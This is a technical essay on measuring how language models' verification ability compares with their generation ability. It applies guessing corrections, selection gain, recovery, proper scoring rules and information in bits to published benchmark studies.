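The second study supports all-or-nothing knowledge more strongly. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) took questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, and randomly removed wrong options to make versions with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 options. They trained small models by reinforcement learning on each version and tested them on all five. The following figures are for Llama 3.1 8B after training on the ten-option version.

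| Options in the test | Accuracy | Guessing-corrected score | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 54% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 70% | 60% | 1.5 |
| 6 | 63% | 56% | 1.6 |
| 8 | 60% | 55% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 59% | 54% | 1.7 |

The corrected score is the same at both ends, while d′ rises by about two-thirds and β more than doubles, from 1.2 to 2.5. Part of the rise in d′ comes from training, since Guo and colleagues found that models do best with the number of options they trained on. When each version of Llama takes the test that matches its training, d′ still rises from 1.2 to 1.7, and the corrected score falls only from 61 to 54 percent.

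The type of question may explain why the two studies disagree. Guo and colleagues' models write out their reasoning before they choose. Extra wrong options are unlikely to mislead a model that works out an answer and then looks for it in the list, though a model that fails to work it out may have to guess. When the task is to find a misspelt sentence, each additional sentence is another chance to see an error where there is none. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) partly fits this explanation. On mathematical word problems, the accuracy of GPT-4o and the Llama models did not differ significantly between 5 and 11 options. On a second set of reasoning questions, every model's accuracy differed significantly, though not always in the same direction.

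Cacioli tried to check whether d′ from a choice among options agrees with dₐ, which measures the same ability from graded scores. Three small models chose among four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions. Their d′ values were 3.31 for the tuned Llama 3, 2.85 for Mistral and 1.91 for the untuned Llama 3. These differed by an average of 1.9 across subject areas from the dₐ values, which were calculated from the probabilities that the models gave to their own answers. Cacioli attributes the difference to easy options, which let the tuned Llama 3 get 97.5 percent right. The two measures also used different wrong answers, so a mismatch does not refute the normal model.

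### A mixture of certain and weak knowledge

The models can be compatible. A language model may know some answers outright and have only weak evidence about others, in which case no single d′ describes it. *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses* (Bradley and Massof, 2019) extends the m-alternative formula to sets of items that differ in difficulty. The know-or-guess model is the extreme case, with overwhelming evidence on some questions and a d′ of zero on the rest.

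A mixture of memorized and unmemorized games can explain the basketball accuracies without any difference between verification and generation ability. Suppose GPT 5.4 had memorized the results of 49 percent of the games and had a d′ of just under 1 for the rest. For those other games, it would judge 68 percent of proposals correctly and, with 1,000 candidates, generate fewer than 2 percent of the scores. Its overall accuracy would then be 84 percent for verification and 50 percent for generation, which matches the published figures.

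The same results are therefore compatible with a lead for verification, a lead for generation or a tie. Asking GPT 5.4 to pick each game's true score from a list that also contains 100 near misses would help decide between them. It should be right about 68 percent of the time if it can identify 68 percent of the results and picks at random for the rest, about 33 percent if it has a d′ of 2.02 on every game, and about 53 percent under the mixture.

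## Can both tasks be given the same chance level by design?

Researchers can avoid comparing two tests with different chance levels by building the verification test from the model's own answers. The model answers each question n times and then picks the answer it thinks is best. Its generation score is the average accuracy of all its answers, and its verification score is the accuracy of its picks. If two of four answers to a question are correct, a random pick is right half the time, so on average random picking scores the same as generation. A model has to tell right answers from wrong ones to do reliably better. Its selection gain is its verification score minus its generation score.

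A know-or-guess model has a selection gain of zero, whatever share of the answers it knows. All its answers to a question it knows are correct and, lucky guesses aside, all its answers to any other question are wrong, so it doesn't matter which one it picks. Selection gain therefore avoids the spurious lead that the raw gap gives to verification. But it measures something narrower than verification in general, because the options exclude any correct answer that the model would recognise but never write.

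### Picking the best of four answers

*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used this design with four answers per question. It tested models from the small Phi-3 to GPT-4-turbo on mathematics problems (GSM8K), trivia (TriviaQA), questions that test truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and instruction following (MT-Bench). Verification was not significantly better than generation in 54 of 56 tests. Both exceptions were on TriviaQA, where LLaMA-2 70B scored 53.2 percent on generation and 56.4 percent on verification, and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 67.1 and 69.2 percent. These models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

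The largest difference was a fall, from 37.1 to 20.2 percent for LLaMA-2 7B on TriviaQA. Picking without regard to content cannot explain this, because the answers were in random order and the score would have stayed near 37 percent. The model did not name a valid option in 25.8 percent of its replies, and Jiang and colleagues scored each of these as the worst of the four answers. If the invalid replies were spread evenly over easy and hard questions, they would account for at most 10 of the 17 points. Asking the model to write out its chosen answer instead of a number raised its score to 29.3 percent, so much of the fall came from the reply format.

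A real advantage can exist even when a test finds no significant one. Jiang and colleagues point out that verification was ahead on nearly every task for four of their strongest models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and two versions of LLaMA-3 70B. It led in 14 of these models' 15 tests, although only one lead was significant. If each lead were a coin flip, 14 or more out of 15 would happen about once in 2,000 tries. That figure overstates the evidence, because the models answered the same questions and the researchers picked these four models after seeing the results. Still, the pattern suggests that verification has a small real advantage.

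Some of the published p-values also look too high. LLaMA-2 13B gained 1.4 points on TriviaQA, with a p-value of 0.07. With the 17,944 TriviaQA questions listed in the paper, that gain would be significant even if the random and chosen answers differed in correctness as often as possible. The significance test may have used only a sample of the questions.

The design may also have left little room for improvement. Jiang and colleagues sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7 so that every answer would be highly probable, and probable answers tend to be alike. Suppose all four answers are right on 40 percent of questions, all four are wrong on another 40 percent, and two are right on the remaining 20 percent. A model that always picked a right answer when there was one would gain only 10 points over random choice, and a model that picked correctly on 60 percent of the mixed questions would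 gain 2. A model could therefore show a small gain whether it is fairly good at telling right answers from wrong ones or can't do so at all. Song and colleagues saw smaller gains when they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.5, which they attribute to less varied answers.

Even when chance levels are equal, the choice of distractors affects the comparison. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong TriviaQA answers with correct answers to other questions, verification accuracy rose far above generation accuracy. Dividing or multiplying the wrong GSM8K answers by 100 also improved verification. A model's own mistakes are harder for it to reject than these altered answers because they were already probable enough under the model for it to generate them.

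### The relative gap is a guessing correction

Song and colleagues have the model filter its answers instead of picking one. Besides the generation-verification gap, which is the gain from filtering, they define a relative gap:

(filtered accuracy − original accuracy)/(1 − original accuracy).

The relative gap is the guessing correction with the generator's accuracy as the chance level. A random filter scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, provided there is at least one correct answer to keep. In the arithmetic example, filtering raises accuracy from 60 to 66.7 percent, so the relative gap is 0.067/0.40 = 0.17.

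Song and colleagues define the relative gap as an average over questions. Applying the same formula to average accuracies can give a very different result. Suppose filtering raises accuracy from 90 to 100 percent on one question and leaves it at 10 percent on another. The relative gaps are 1 and 0, so their average is 0.5. But average accuracy rises from 50 to 55 percent, which gives a relative gap of 0.1.

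The published results seem to mix the two calculations. When the verifier's score is the probability it gives to the label "Correct", the relative gaps for most models match the formula applied to average accuracies, but they don't match when the verifier reasons in writing first. For Qwen-1.5 7B on GSM8K, the published relative gaps are 15.3 percent for the first method and 14.1 percent for written reasoning with a yes/no verdict, so the methods look about equally good. Using average accuracies for both gives 15.3 and 8.7 percent.

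The choice between absolute and relative gaps also affects the results when one model checks another. The next table gives the gaps for four sizes of Qwen-2 on GSM8K, with the probability of "Correct" as the score. The last column is the relative gap calculated from the average accuracies.

| Generator | Accuracy | Gap, 0.5B verifier | Gap, 1.5B verifier | Gap, 7B verifier | Gap, 72B verifier | Relative gap, 72B verifier |
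|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% | 3.4 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 24.9 | 34% |
| 1.5B | 48.8% | 5.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 21.6 | 42% |
| 7B | 76.4% | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 11.5 | 49% |
| 72B | 81.7% | −4.1 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 13% |

Song and colleagues conclude that the gap grows with the verifier's ability and shrinks with the generator's, because a better generator's errors are harder to detect. The relative gaps support only part of this. With the 72B verifier, the absolute gap falls from 25 to 11 points across the three smaller generators because there are fewer errors to remove, but the relative gap, which is the share of the possible improvement, rises from 34 to 49 percent. The 72B model's errors do seem harder to detect, and not only for the 72B model itself, since the 7B verifier's relative gap on them is just 5 percent.

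The reverse problem affects their finding that the relative gap grows with training compute. The absolute gap showed no clear trend. When Qwen-1.5 models reasoned in writing and scored their own answers from 1 to 10, the absolute gap was 2.1 points for the 4B model and 2.5 for the 72B model, while the published relative gap rose from 6.9 to 15.0 percent. Most of that rise comes from the denominator, the error rate, which is about half as large for the 72B model.

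Qwen-2 72B showed almost no gap on the factual questions in Natural Questions. It answered 41 percent correctly, and filtering changed its accuracy by less than half a point. A model that either knows an answer or guesses would produce the same result. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 9 to 26 percent on four-by-four sudoku puzzles, which can be checked against simple rules. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing, so a task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for some models to check.

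### The best attainable score

A picker cannot choose a correct answer if the generator never wrote one, so its best possible score is coverage (also called pass@k), the share of questions with at least one correct candidate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem in the MATH benchmark 27 percent of the time. With enough samples, coverage reaches 98 percent, but picking the most common answer gets only about 43 percent right.

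Dividing the selection gain by the largest gain available puts these figures on a scale from random to perfect picking:

recovery = (accuracy of picks − generation accuracy)/(coverage − generation accuracy).

The majority vote has a recovery of (43 − 27)/(98 − 27) = 23 percent. Lucky guesses inflate coverage and so lower recovery. Recovery is only comparable between studies that use the same number of candidates.

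*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* gives the figures needed to calculate recovery for 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. The paper compares Weaver, which combines the scores of 33 other models, with a method in which Llama checks its own answers. The first answer's accuracy is used here as the estimate of generation accuracy.

| Benchmark | First answer | Self-verification | Weaver | Coverage | Recovery, self-verification | Recovery, Weaver |
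|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.0% | 78.1% | 93.4% | 98.6% | 0% | 75% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9% | 43.1% | 72.1% | 81.0% | 1% | 77% |
| MMLU College | 82.6% | 82.0% | 94.9% | 96.0% | −4% | 92% |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 69.5% | 90.2% | 92.0% | −2% | 92% |

Self-verification did no better than random picking on any of the four. There was plenty of room to do better than random picking, since Weaver recovered at least three quarters of the possible gain from the same generator.

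How a researcher asks for the choice can matter as much as the verifier's knowledge. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate four chatbot replies to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Recovery was only 21 percent. GPT-5 used about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs tied, and a picker can only break a tie at random. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which reply was better raised recovery from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. The pairs included 500 very easy ones that inflated both figures, and the benefit was less consistent with four replies to choose from.

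With two candidates, recovery is the guessing correction for a pairwise choice. The choice matters only if one answer is right and the other wrong, so a verifier that is right on a share q of these mixed pairs has a recovery of 2q − 1. Landesberg's pairs fit this formula closely. Counting ties as half right, GPT-5's accuracy was 60.5 percent with ratings and 80.6 percent with direct comparison, or 21.0 and 61.2 percent after correction.

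Some studies use a zero point other than random picking. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge's picks with the generator's greedy answer, which is produced by always choosing the most probable next token. Greedy answers are often better than sampled ones, so on this scale a random picker scored −0.19 when choosing among ten answers. Four of the ten judges scored below zero, but all ten beat random picking. Prometheus-2 7B scored −0.11, so using it was worse than taking the greedy answer. Rescaled so that random picking scores zero, it gets about +0.07, which is evidence of weak discrimination. The greedy baseline is useful for deciding whether to use a judge, but random picking is the right zero point for measuring discrimination.

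### The same verifier with different generators

Selection gain depends on the generator even when the verifier's behaviour stays the same. Let a be generation accuracy, t the true-accept rate and f the false-accept rate. The verifier accepts a share s = at + (1 − a)f of all answers, and at of them are correct, so

filtered accuracy = at/s.

Subtracting a and dividing by 1 − a gives the relative gain, which simplifies to a(t − f)/s, or Youden's J multiplied by a/s.

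The next table uses GPT 5.4's rates on the basketball scores, 0.80 and 0.12. The last two columns give recovery if the verifier picks at random among the answers it accepts, or among all the answers if it accepts none. They assume that each answer has the same chance of being correct, independently of the others.

| Generation accuracy | Filtered accuracy | Gain | Relative gain | Recovery, two candidates | Recovery, four candidates |
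|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The absolute gain peaks at 44 points, when the generator is right 28 percent of the time, and shrinks towards zero at both extremes. The relative gain rises steadily with the generator's accuracy, so it would make the verifier look more than twice as good in the last row as in the first. Recovery with two candidates always equals J, so two candidates are best for studying the verifier itself. With four candidates, recovery still depends on the generator, though less than the relative gain does.

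Filtering also favours strict verifiers. A verifier with rates of 0.70 and 0.02 has the same J of 0.68, but it would raise a generator's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.97. One with rates of 0.98 and 0.30 would raise it only to 0.77. The cost of strictness is that more questions end up with no accepted answer. Iyengar proves that if a system picks at random among the accepted answers and fails when there are none, its accuracy with n samples is

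(at/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ].

For the basketball rates and a generation accuracy of 0.50, this is 0.40 with one sample and 0.80 with four, and it approaches 0.87 as the number of samples grows. Using the verifier with one sample is less accurate than using no verifier because the verifier rejects a fifth of the correct answers.

These calculations may not hold for GPT 5.4, which might accept its own mistakes more often than the false scores that Davidson and colleagues made. The formula for n samples also assumes that all questions are equally hard, which is not true of MATH, for example. If GPT 5.4 always got the same half of the games right and the other half wrong, 87 percent of the accepted answers would still be correct, because the filter would discard most of the wrong answers. But a system that had to answer every game would stay at 50 percent accuracy however many samples it drew.

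### Verifier gain

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same conversion to compare 37 models on nine benchmarks. It defines verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's accuracy. The paper presents this as the improvement from sampling answers until the verifier accepts one, with no limit on attempts. Because verifier gain is calculated from answers pooled across questions, it overstates that improvement when difficulty varies, as in the half-known games. In the paper's tests, verifier gain correlated with the actual improvement, more strongly with ten attempts than with three. The correlation shows that verifier gain ranks pairs of models well, but not that the predicted gains are the right size.

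Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of other model families. A verifier was also more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled its own. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after post-training (the training that follows initial training on text) to study reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Post-training made the models better at solving problems and raised the gain from checking other families' answers, but lowered the gain from self-verification.

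Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, so a separate check adds little. They found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of those from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This fits their explanation, though such phrases don't show that a check caught anything.

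Self-verification gain fell after post-training partly because the generator improved along with the verifier, leaving fewer errors to remove. In the basketball example, raising generation accuracy from 0.50 to 0.90 cuts the gain from 37 points to 8 with no change in the verifier. When a model checks another family's answers, its own post-training does not change their accuracy, so its gain does not shrink for this reason. But the false-accept rate in self-verification also rose after post-training, and the smaller number of errors does not explain that rise. Either the models became more inclined to trust their own answers, or their remaining mistakes were harder to spot.

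## Can probability scores and bits supply a common unit?

A verifier can output the probability that an answer is correct instead of accepting or rejecting it, and a generator assigns a probability to every answer it might write. Scoring each by the probability it assigned to the truth would measure both tasks in the same unit, but the choice of scoring rule affects which ability scores higher.

A verifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that 70 percent of the answers it rates at 0.7 are correct. A calibrated verifier may still be unable to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On a test where half the answers are correct, for example, a verifier that assigns 0.5 to every answer is perfectly calibrated.

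The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The logarithmic score is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability given to the true outcome. Lower is better for both, and both are proper scoring rules, meaning forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

A skill score compares a forecast with a reference forecast that always states the base rate:

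skill = 1 − (score of the forecast)/(score of the reference).

The reference forecast has a skill of 0 and a perfect forecast has a skill of 1, much as in the guessing correction. However, blind guessing has a skill of 0 only if the stated probabilities reflect the guessing. A verifier that flips a coin and states the result as a certainty has a Brier score of 0.5 on a balanced test, which gives it a skill of −1.

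GPT 5.4 accepted or rejected each basketball score without giving a probability. One can treat an acceptance as a probability of 100 percent and a rejection as 0 percent, or use the share of scores with each verdict that were true. That share was 0.80/(0.80 + 0.12) = 87 percent for accepted scores and 0.20/(0.20 + 0.88) = 19 percent for rejected ones.

| Forecast | Brier score | Brier skill | Logarithmic score | Logarithmic skill |
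|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Verdicts as certainties (1 or 0) | 0.16 | 0.36 | Infinite | −∞ |
| Calibrated verdicts (0.87 or 0.19) | 0.134 | 0.47 | 0.63 bits | 0.37 |

The logarithmic score is infinite in the middle row because a single wrong forecast made with certainty has a q of 0. Replacing the certainties with calibrated probabilities improves both scores without changing the verifier's knowledge.

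The calibrated Brier skill is the square of the Matthews correlation, 0.68², so it also depends on the base rate. If only 5 percent of the proposed scores were true, an accepted score would be right 26 percent of the time and the skill would fall to 0.17.

### Confidence in one's own answers

A model that states its confidence in its own answer is verifying that answer, even if it does so in the same reply. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) separated answering from verifying. Their models answered a question, then were given the question and answer together and labeled the answer true or false. The verifier's score was the probability of the label "true", which they called P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding examples mainly improved calibration rather than AUROC.

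They also found that answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were more accurate than the average answer, and that this advantage grew with model size. They took this as a sign that verification improves faster than generation. But the advantage is a selection gain, which can grow as a weak generator improves even if the verifier stays the same.

Kadavath and colleagues give 0.25 as the chance level for Brier scores, but note that small models easily score well on programming problems because almost all their answers are wrong. If 2 percent of the answers are correct, a model that always gives its answers a 2 percent chance of being correct gets a Brier score of about 0.02, but has zero skill relative to the base rate.

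A verifier can also rank answers perfectly and still have negative skill. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, describe a model that gives 0.9 to every correct answer and 0.8 to every incorrect one. Its AUROC is 1, but if half of its answers are correct, its Brier score is 0.325 and its skill is −0.30. Across 14 models, they found that AUROC rose with accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) found no systematic effect of model size or subject difficulty on how well five newer models ranked their answers by confidence. It calls its ranking measure "calibration AUC", which is easy to confuse with calibration in the usual sense.

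The reference forecast can change the ranking of forecasters. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models for an answer and a confidence on 200 questions with four options. Its reference is a Brier score of 0.1875, which a random guesser earns by always stating 25 percent. Five models scored worse, but that does not show that their confidence was useless. A model that was right half the time and always stated 50 percent would score 0.25, which is worse than the guesser's score, even though the model would be more accurate and equally well calibrated.

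The last column of the next table uses each respondent's own accuracy as the reference instead. The human was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question.

| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier score | Skill against 0.1875 | Skill against own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Human | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The two look equal with the fixed reference, but the human's confidence better indicated which answers were right. A quarter of the questions had answers that only someone who had been at a particular place or event could know, so recognising those questions would account for part of the skill.

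Models can also predict their success before they have an answer to judge. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of resolving, and to state its chances. Its forecasts averaged 62 percent, but it resolved only 9 of the 87 valid problems, or 10 percent. The AUROC was 0.71, but the Brier score was 0.351, compared with 0.093 for always stating the actual success rate, so the skill was about −2.8. Much of this poor score was due to the design, because the lowest allowed forecast was 0.50 and even the best possible forecasts within that limit would have scored 0.22. Replacing each forecast with the success rate of problems with similar forecasts raises the skill to about 0.11, but this figure is optimistic because the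 same nine successes are used both to adjust the forecasts and to score them.

Good calibration does not guarantee good selection either, because a verifier can be calibrated without being able to tell apart answers to the same question. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a verifier that evaluates all the candidate answers to a question together. It had better Brier scores than verifiers that evaluate one answer at a time, and it improved best-of-64 accuracy by up to 6 percent. Kim and colleagues attribute this gain to better calibration, but it must come from better discrimination within questions, which the Brier score also rewards.

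### The probability of the correct answer

The counterpart for generation is the total probability that a model gives to all wordings of the correct answer. If a model replies "Paris" with probability 0.3, "It's Paris" with 0.2 and "The capital of France is Paris" with 0.1, the correct answer has a probability of 0.6 and a logarithmic score of 0.74 bits. Counting only the first wording would raise the score to 1.74 bits and make the model look much less knowledgeable.

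The average probability of the correct answer equals the generation accuracy when the model samples at a temperature of 1. But accuracy is not a proper scoring rule. A model that is 60 percent sure of an answer maximizes its expected accuracy by giving that answer every time, although its logarithmic score would then be infinite if the answer was ever wrong.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied whether these probabilities are calibrated. They sampled many answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning and treated the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models, which have only been trained to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models and base models that reasoned in writing before answering were not reliably calibrated.

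The proposed explanation is that a base model that is right 60 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident could reduce its training loss by giving those answers less probability, so training should remove such mismatches. This explanation holds only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Written reasoning makes that prediction harder, and reinforcement learning rewards something other than accurate prediction of text.

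A tuned model's raw probabilities can therefore understate the information it contains. Kadavath and colleagues found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected a tuned model's calibration on several tests. A comparison of logarithmic scores should use a generator and a verifier recalibrated in the same way, preferably on questions not used in the comparison. The comparison also needs enough samples, because a correct answer that appears in none of them would have an estimated probability of zero.

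### The correlation in RankAlign

*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares generation and verification on the same candidate answers. For the statement that a poodle is a mammal, the generator's score is the log-odds of "mammal" as the next word after "A poodle is a kind of". The validator's score is the log-odds of "yes" over "no" when the prompt asks whether a poodle is a mammal. The paper defines the generator-validator gap as a lack of correlation between these scores. For longer answers, it uses only the first token, so different answers that start with the same token can get the same generator score.

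The correlation measures how consistently the generator and validator score answers, not how their abilities compare. Adding a constant to every validator score, or doubling them all, leaves it unchanged. It would be perfect if both preferred the same wrong answers, and it can be low when both do well. The next table shows this for Gemma-2-2B before and after training that made the validator rank answers in the generator's order. Both datasets contain only correct answers. The last column gives the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer's first token, so a perfect score is 1.

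| Dataset | Correlation | Correct answers accepted | Generator's average reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting a missing word) | 0.06 → 0.60 | 91% → 68% | 0.79 → 0.53 |
| TriviaQA | 0.19 → 0.57 | 64% → 40% | 0.53 → 0.10 |

Before training on LAMBADA, both abilities were strong and the correlation was almost zero. Training raised the correlation, but the generator got worse and the validator accepted fewer correct answers. The fall in acceptance could be a shift in criterion, since a validator that accepts everything would score 100 percent on these datasets, but such a shift would not explain the generator's decline. Other results were better. On a test of word categories, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.94 with little change in either ability. The paper's claim to close the gap by 31.8 percent on average refers to a rise of 0.318 in the correlation, not to one ability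 catching up with the other.

### The basketball results in bits

In *The Magical Number Seven*, Miller defines a bit as the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives. Doubling the number of alternatives adds one bit, so identifying one of m equally likely answers takes log₂ m bits. The information in a model's reply is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty.

On a balanced yes/no test, the uncertainty about each proposal starts at 1 bit. GPT 5.4's verdicts reduce this to an average of 0.63 bits, which is the calibrated logarithmic score, so each verdict provides an average of 0.37 bits of information.

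For generation, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely basketball scores, or 9.97 bits of uncertainty. GPT 5.4's answer is right half of the time. Whether it is right is worth 1 bit of remaining uncertainty, and if it is wrong, any of the other 999 scores could be the true one. The answer therefore carries

log₂ 1,000 − 1 − 0.5 × log₂ 999 ≈ 4.0 bits.

This assumes the errors are spread evenly. If every wrong answer were one of 40 near misses, less uncertainty would remain and the answer would carry about 6.3 bits, even though generation accuracy would be the same.

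Generation carries about 11 times as much information as a verdict, but this doesn't mean that GPT 5.4 is 11 times better at generating than at verifying. A verdict on a balanced test can never carry more than 1 bit, however good the verifier is. Bits measure how much information is delivered, not how hard it was to obtain. Copying a random 20-digit number from a prompt delivers 66 bits to someone who hasn't seen the number, while deciding whether a famous conjecture is true delivers at most 1 bit.

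The same information can also help more on one test than on another. Suppose a student in the experiment by Freund and colleagues remembers only that the correct digit is between 6 and 9, which provides log₂(9/4) ≈ 1.2 bits of information. If the student guesses among those four digits, they will recall the correct one 25 percent of the time. If they choose between the correct digit and a random wrong one, they will be right 81 percent of the time.

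The two figures for GPT 5.4 also describe information about different things. A verdict is about whether one proposal is true, while an answer is about which score is true. One way to make them comparable is to imagine GPT 5.4 judging all 1,000 scores of a game separately. If it accepted the true one with probability t = 0.80 and each false one with probability f = 0.12, independently, its verdicts together would carry about

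t log₂(t/f) + (1 − t) log₂[(1 − t)/(1 − f)] ≈ 1.8 bits

about the true score, less than half of the 4.0 bits from generation. But the false-accept rate of 0.12 comes from near misses. If GPT 5.4 accepted fewer than about 2 percent of the false scores across the whole list, verification would carry more information than generation.

### Dividing by the ceiling

Another option is to divide each figure by its maximum, which is 1 bit for the verdict and log₂ m for the answer. This gives the logarithmic skill score, which is 37 percent for verification and 40 percent for generation with 1,000 candidates, a difference well within the margin of error. With fewer than about 200 candidates, verification would score higher.

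Brier skill gives a different result. If GPT 5.4's answers get their calibrated probability of 0.50 and the other 999 scores share the rest equally, generation has a Brier skill of 0.25, compared with 0.47 for verification. These values are roughly the squares of the guessing-corrected scores, 0.50 and 0.68, so verification stays ahead. The generator gets much more credit for narrowing down a long list under the logarithmic score.

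Dividing by the ceiling would be fair if equal ability always produced equal shares of the ceiling. The next table shows whether this holds for three hypothetical models that each have the same knowledge or evidence in both tasks. The generation task has 1,000 candidates.

| Model | Verification | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Knows half of the answers, guesses the rest without saying so | 0.19 bits (19%) | 4.0 bits (40%) |
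| Knows half of the answers, says when it doesn't know | 0.50 bits (50%) | 5.0 bits (50%) |
| Has a d′ of 2 for every question | 0.37 bits (37%) | 0.7 bits (7%) |

The shares are equal only when the model has either full information about an answer or none, and reports which. If it doesn't mark its guesses, the verifier loses more than half of its information because its lucky verdicts can't be distinguished from its informed ones. The generator loses only a fifth, since a lucky guess among 1,000 scores is rare. Graded evidence instead lowers the generator's share relative to the verifier's, because it is seldom enough to pick the right score out of 1,000.

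Research on human memory gives a further reason to doubt that both tasks draw on the same information. In Tulving's *When is recall higher than recognition?*, 16 people learned 48 pairs of words until they had recalled them perfectly twice, then failed to recognise about 10 percent of the second words on a recognition test. Tulving concluded that recall cues can give better access to a memory than recognition cues. A share of the ceiling measures how much information a person or model delivered with one task's cues, and the other task's cues may be better or worse.

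## Which published gaps survive correction?

Correcting for blind guessing removes some published gaps between verification and generation and leaves others nearly intact. For a verification score V on a test with chance level c, the guessing correction lowers the score by

(1 − V) × c/(1 − c).

Correction lowers a verifier's score by its full error rate on a balanced yes/no test, but by only a quarter of its error rate on a test with five options. A published lead is therefore most likely to disappear if it comes from an inaccurate verifier on a yes/no test.

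### Chatbots answering news questions

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* tested six chatbots on the same questions in two formats. The questions came from BBC News reports in six languages from one day in April 2026. The chatbots, which could search the web, chose among five options in one format and wrote their own answers in the other. Three language models graded the written answers. The test produced 850 pairs of answers.

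The chatbots chose the right option 86.9 percent of the time and wrote a correct answer 70.2 to 71.1 percent of the time, depending on the grader. Chance accuracy is 20 percent for choosing and about zero for writing, so the correction lowers the multiple-choice score to (0.869 − 0.20)/0.80 = 83.6 percent. Most of the gap survives, shrinking from about 16 points to about 13.

The correction has a larger effect on differences between chatbots. GPT-4o mini's raw gap was about twice Gemini 3 Pro's, which the researchers take as a sign that GPT-4o mini relied more on ruling out options. But blind guessing also helps weak models most. If the two models' multiple-choice accuracy that day matched their averages in the main study two months earlier (69.0 and 93.7 percent), the corrected gaps would be about 14 points for GPT-4o mini and 9 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's figure also leaves out Hindi,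 the hardest language for every chatbot.

Blind guessing may be too low a baseline. With web search switched off, models chose the right option for 51 to 61 percent of the questions about the US and Canada, even though the events were too recent to be in their training data. Using the average of about 57 percent as the chance level would lower the multiple-choice score to 70 percent and eliminate the gap, but it would overcorrect, because the same background knowledge would also help with some open questions, and the study did not test free response without search. The 13-point gap is measured against a guesser who knows nothing about the news, and it could be much smaller against an informed one.

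One of GPT-5's answers shows how multiple-choice options can turn a rough estimate into a correct answer. When asked for the rate of gun licences in British Columbia, GPT-5 calculated about 6,050 per 100,000 people from other figures and picked the closest option, 6,240, which was correct. A grader could well have rejected 6,050 if the question had been open-ended. Options may also help a chatbot with web access by giving it search terms.

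### GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Davidson and colleagues average their published gaps for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 over closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, NBA scores and Mega Millions lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Chance accuracy is 50 percent for verification and about zero for generation. The values in the last column of the next table come from applying the correction to the published accuracies, and rounding could shift each value by up to 1.5 points.

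| Model | Generation | Verification | Raw gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 28 | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 33 | −4 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 39 | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 18 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 20 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 31 | −2 |

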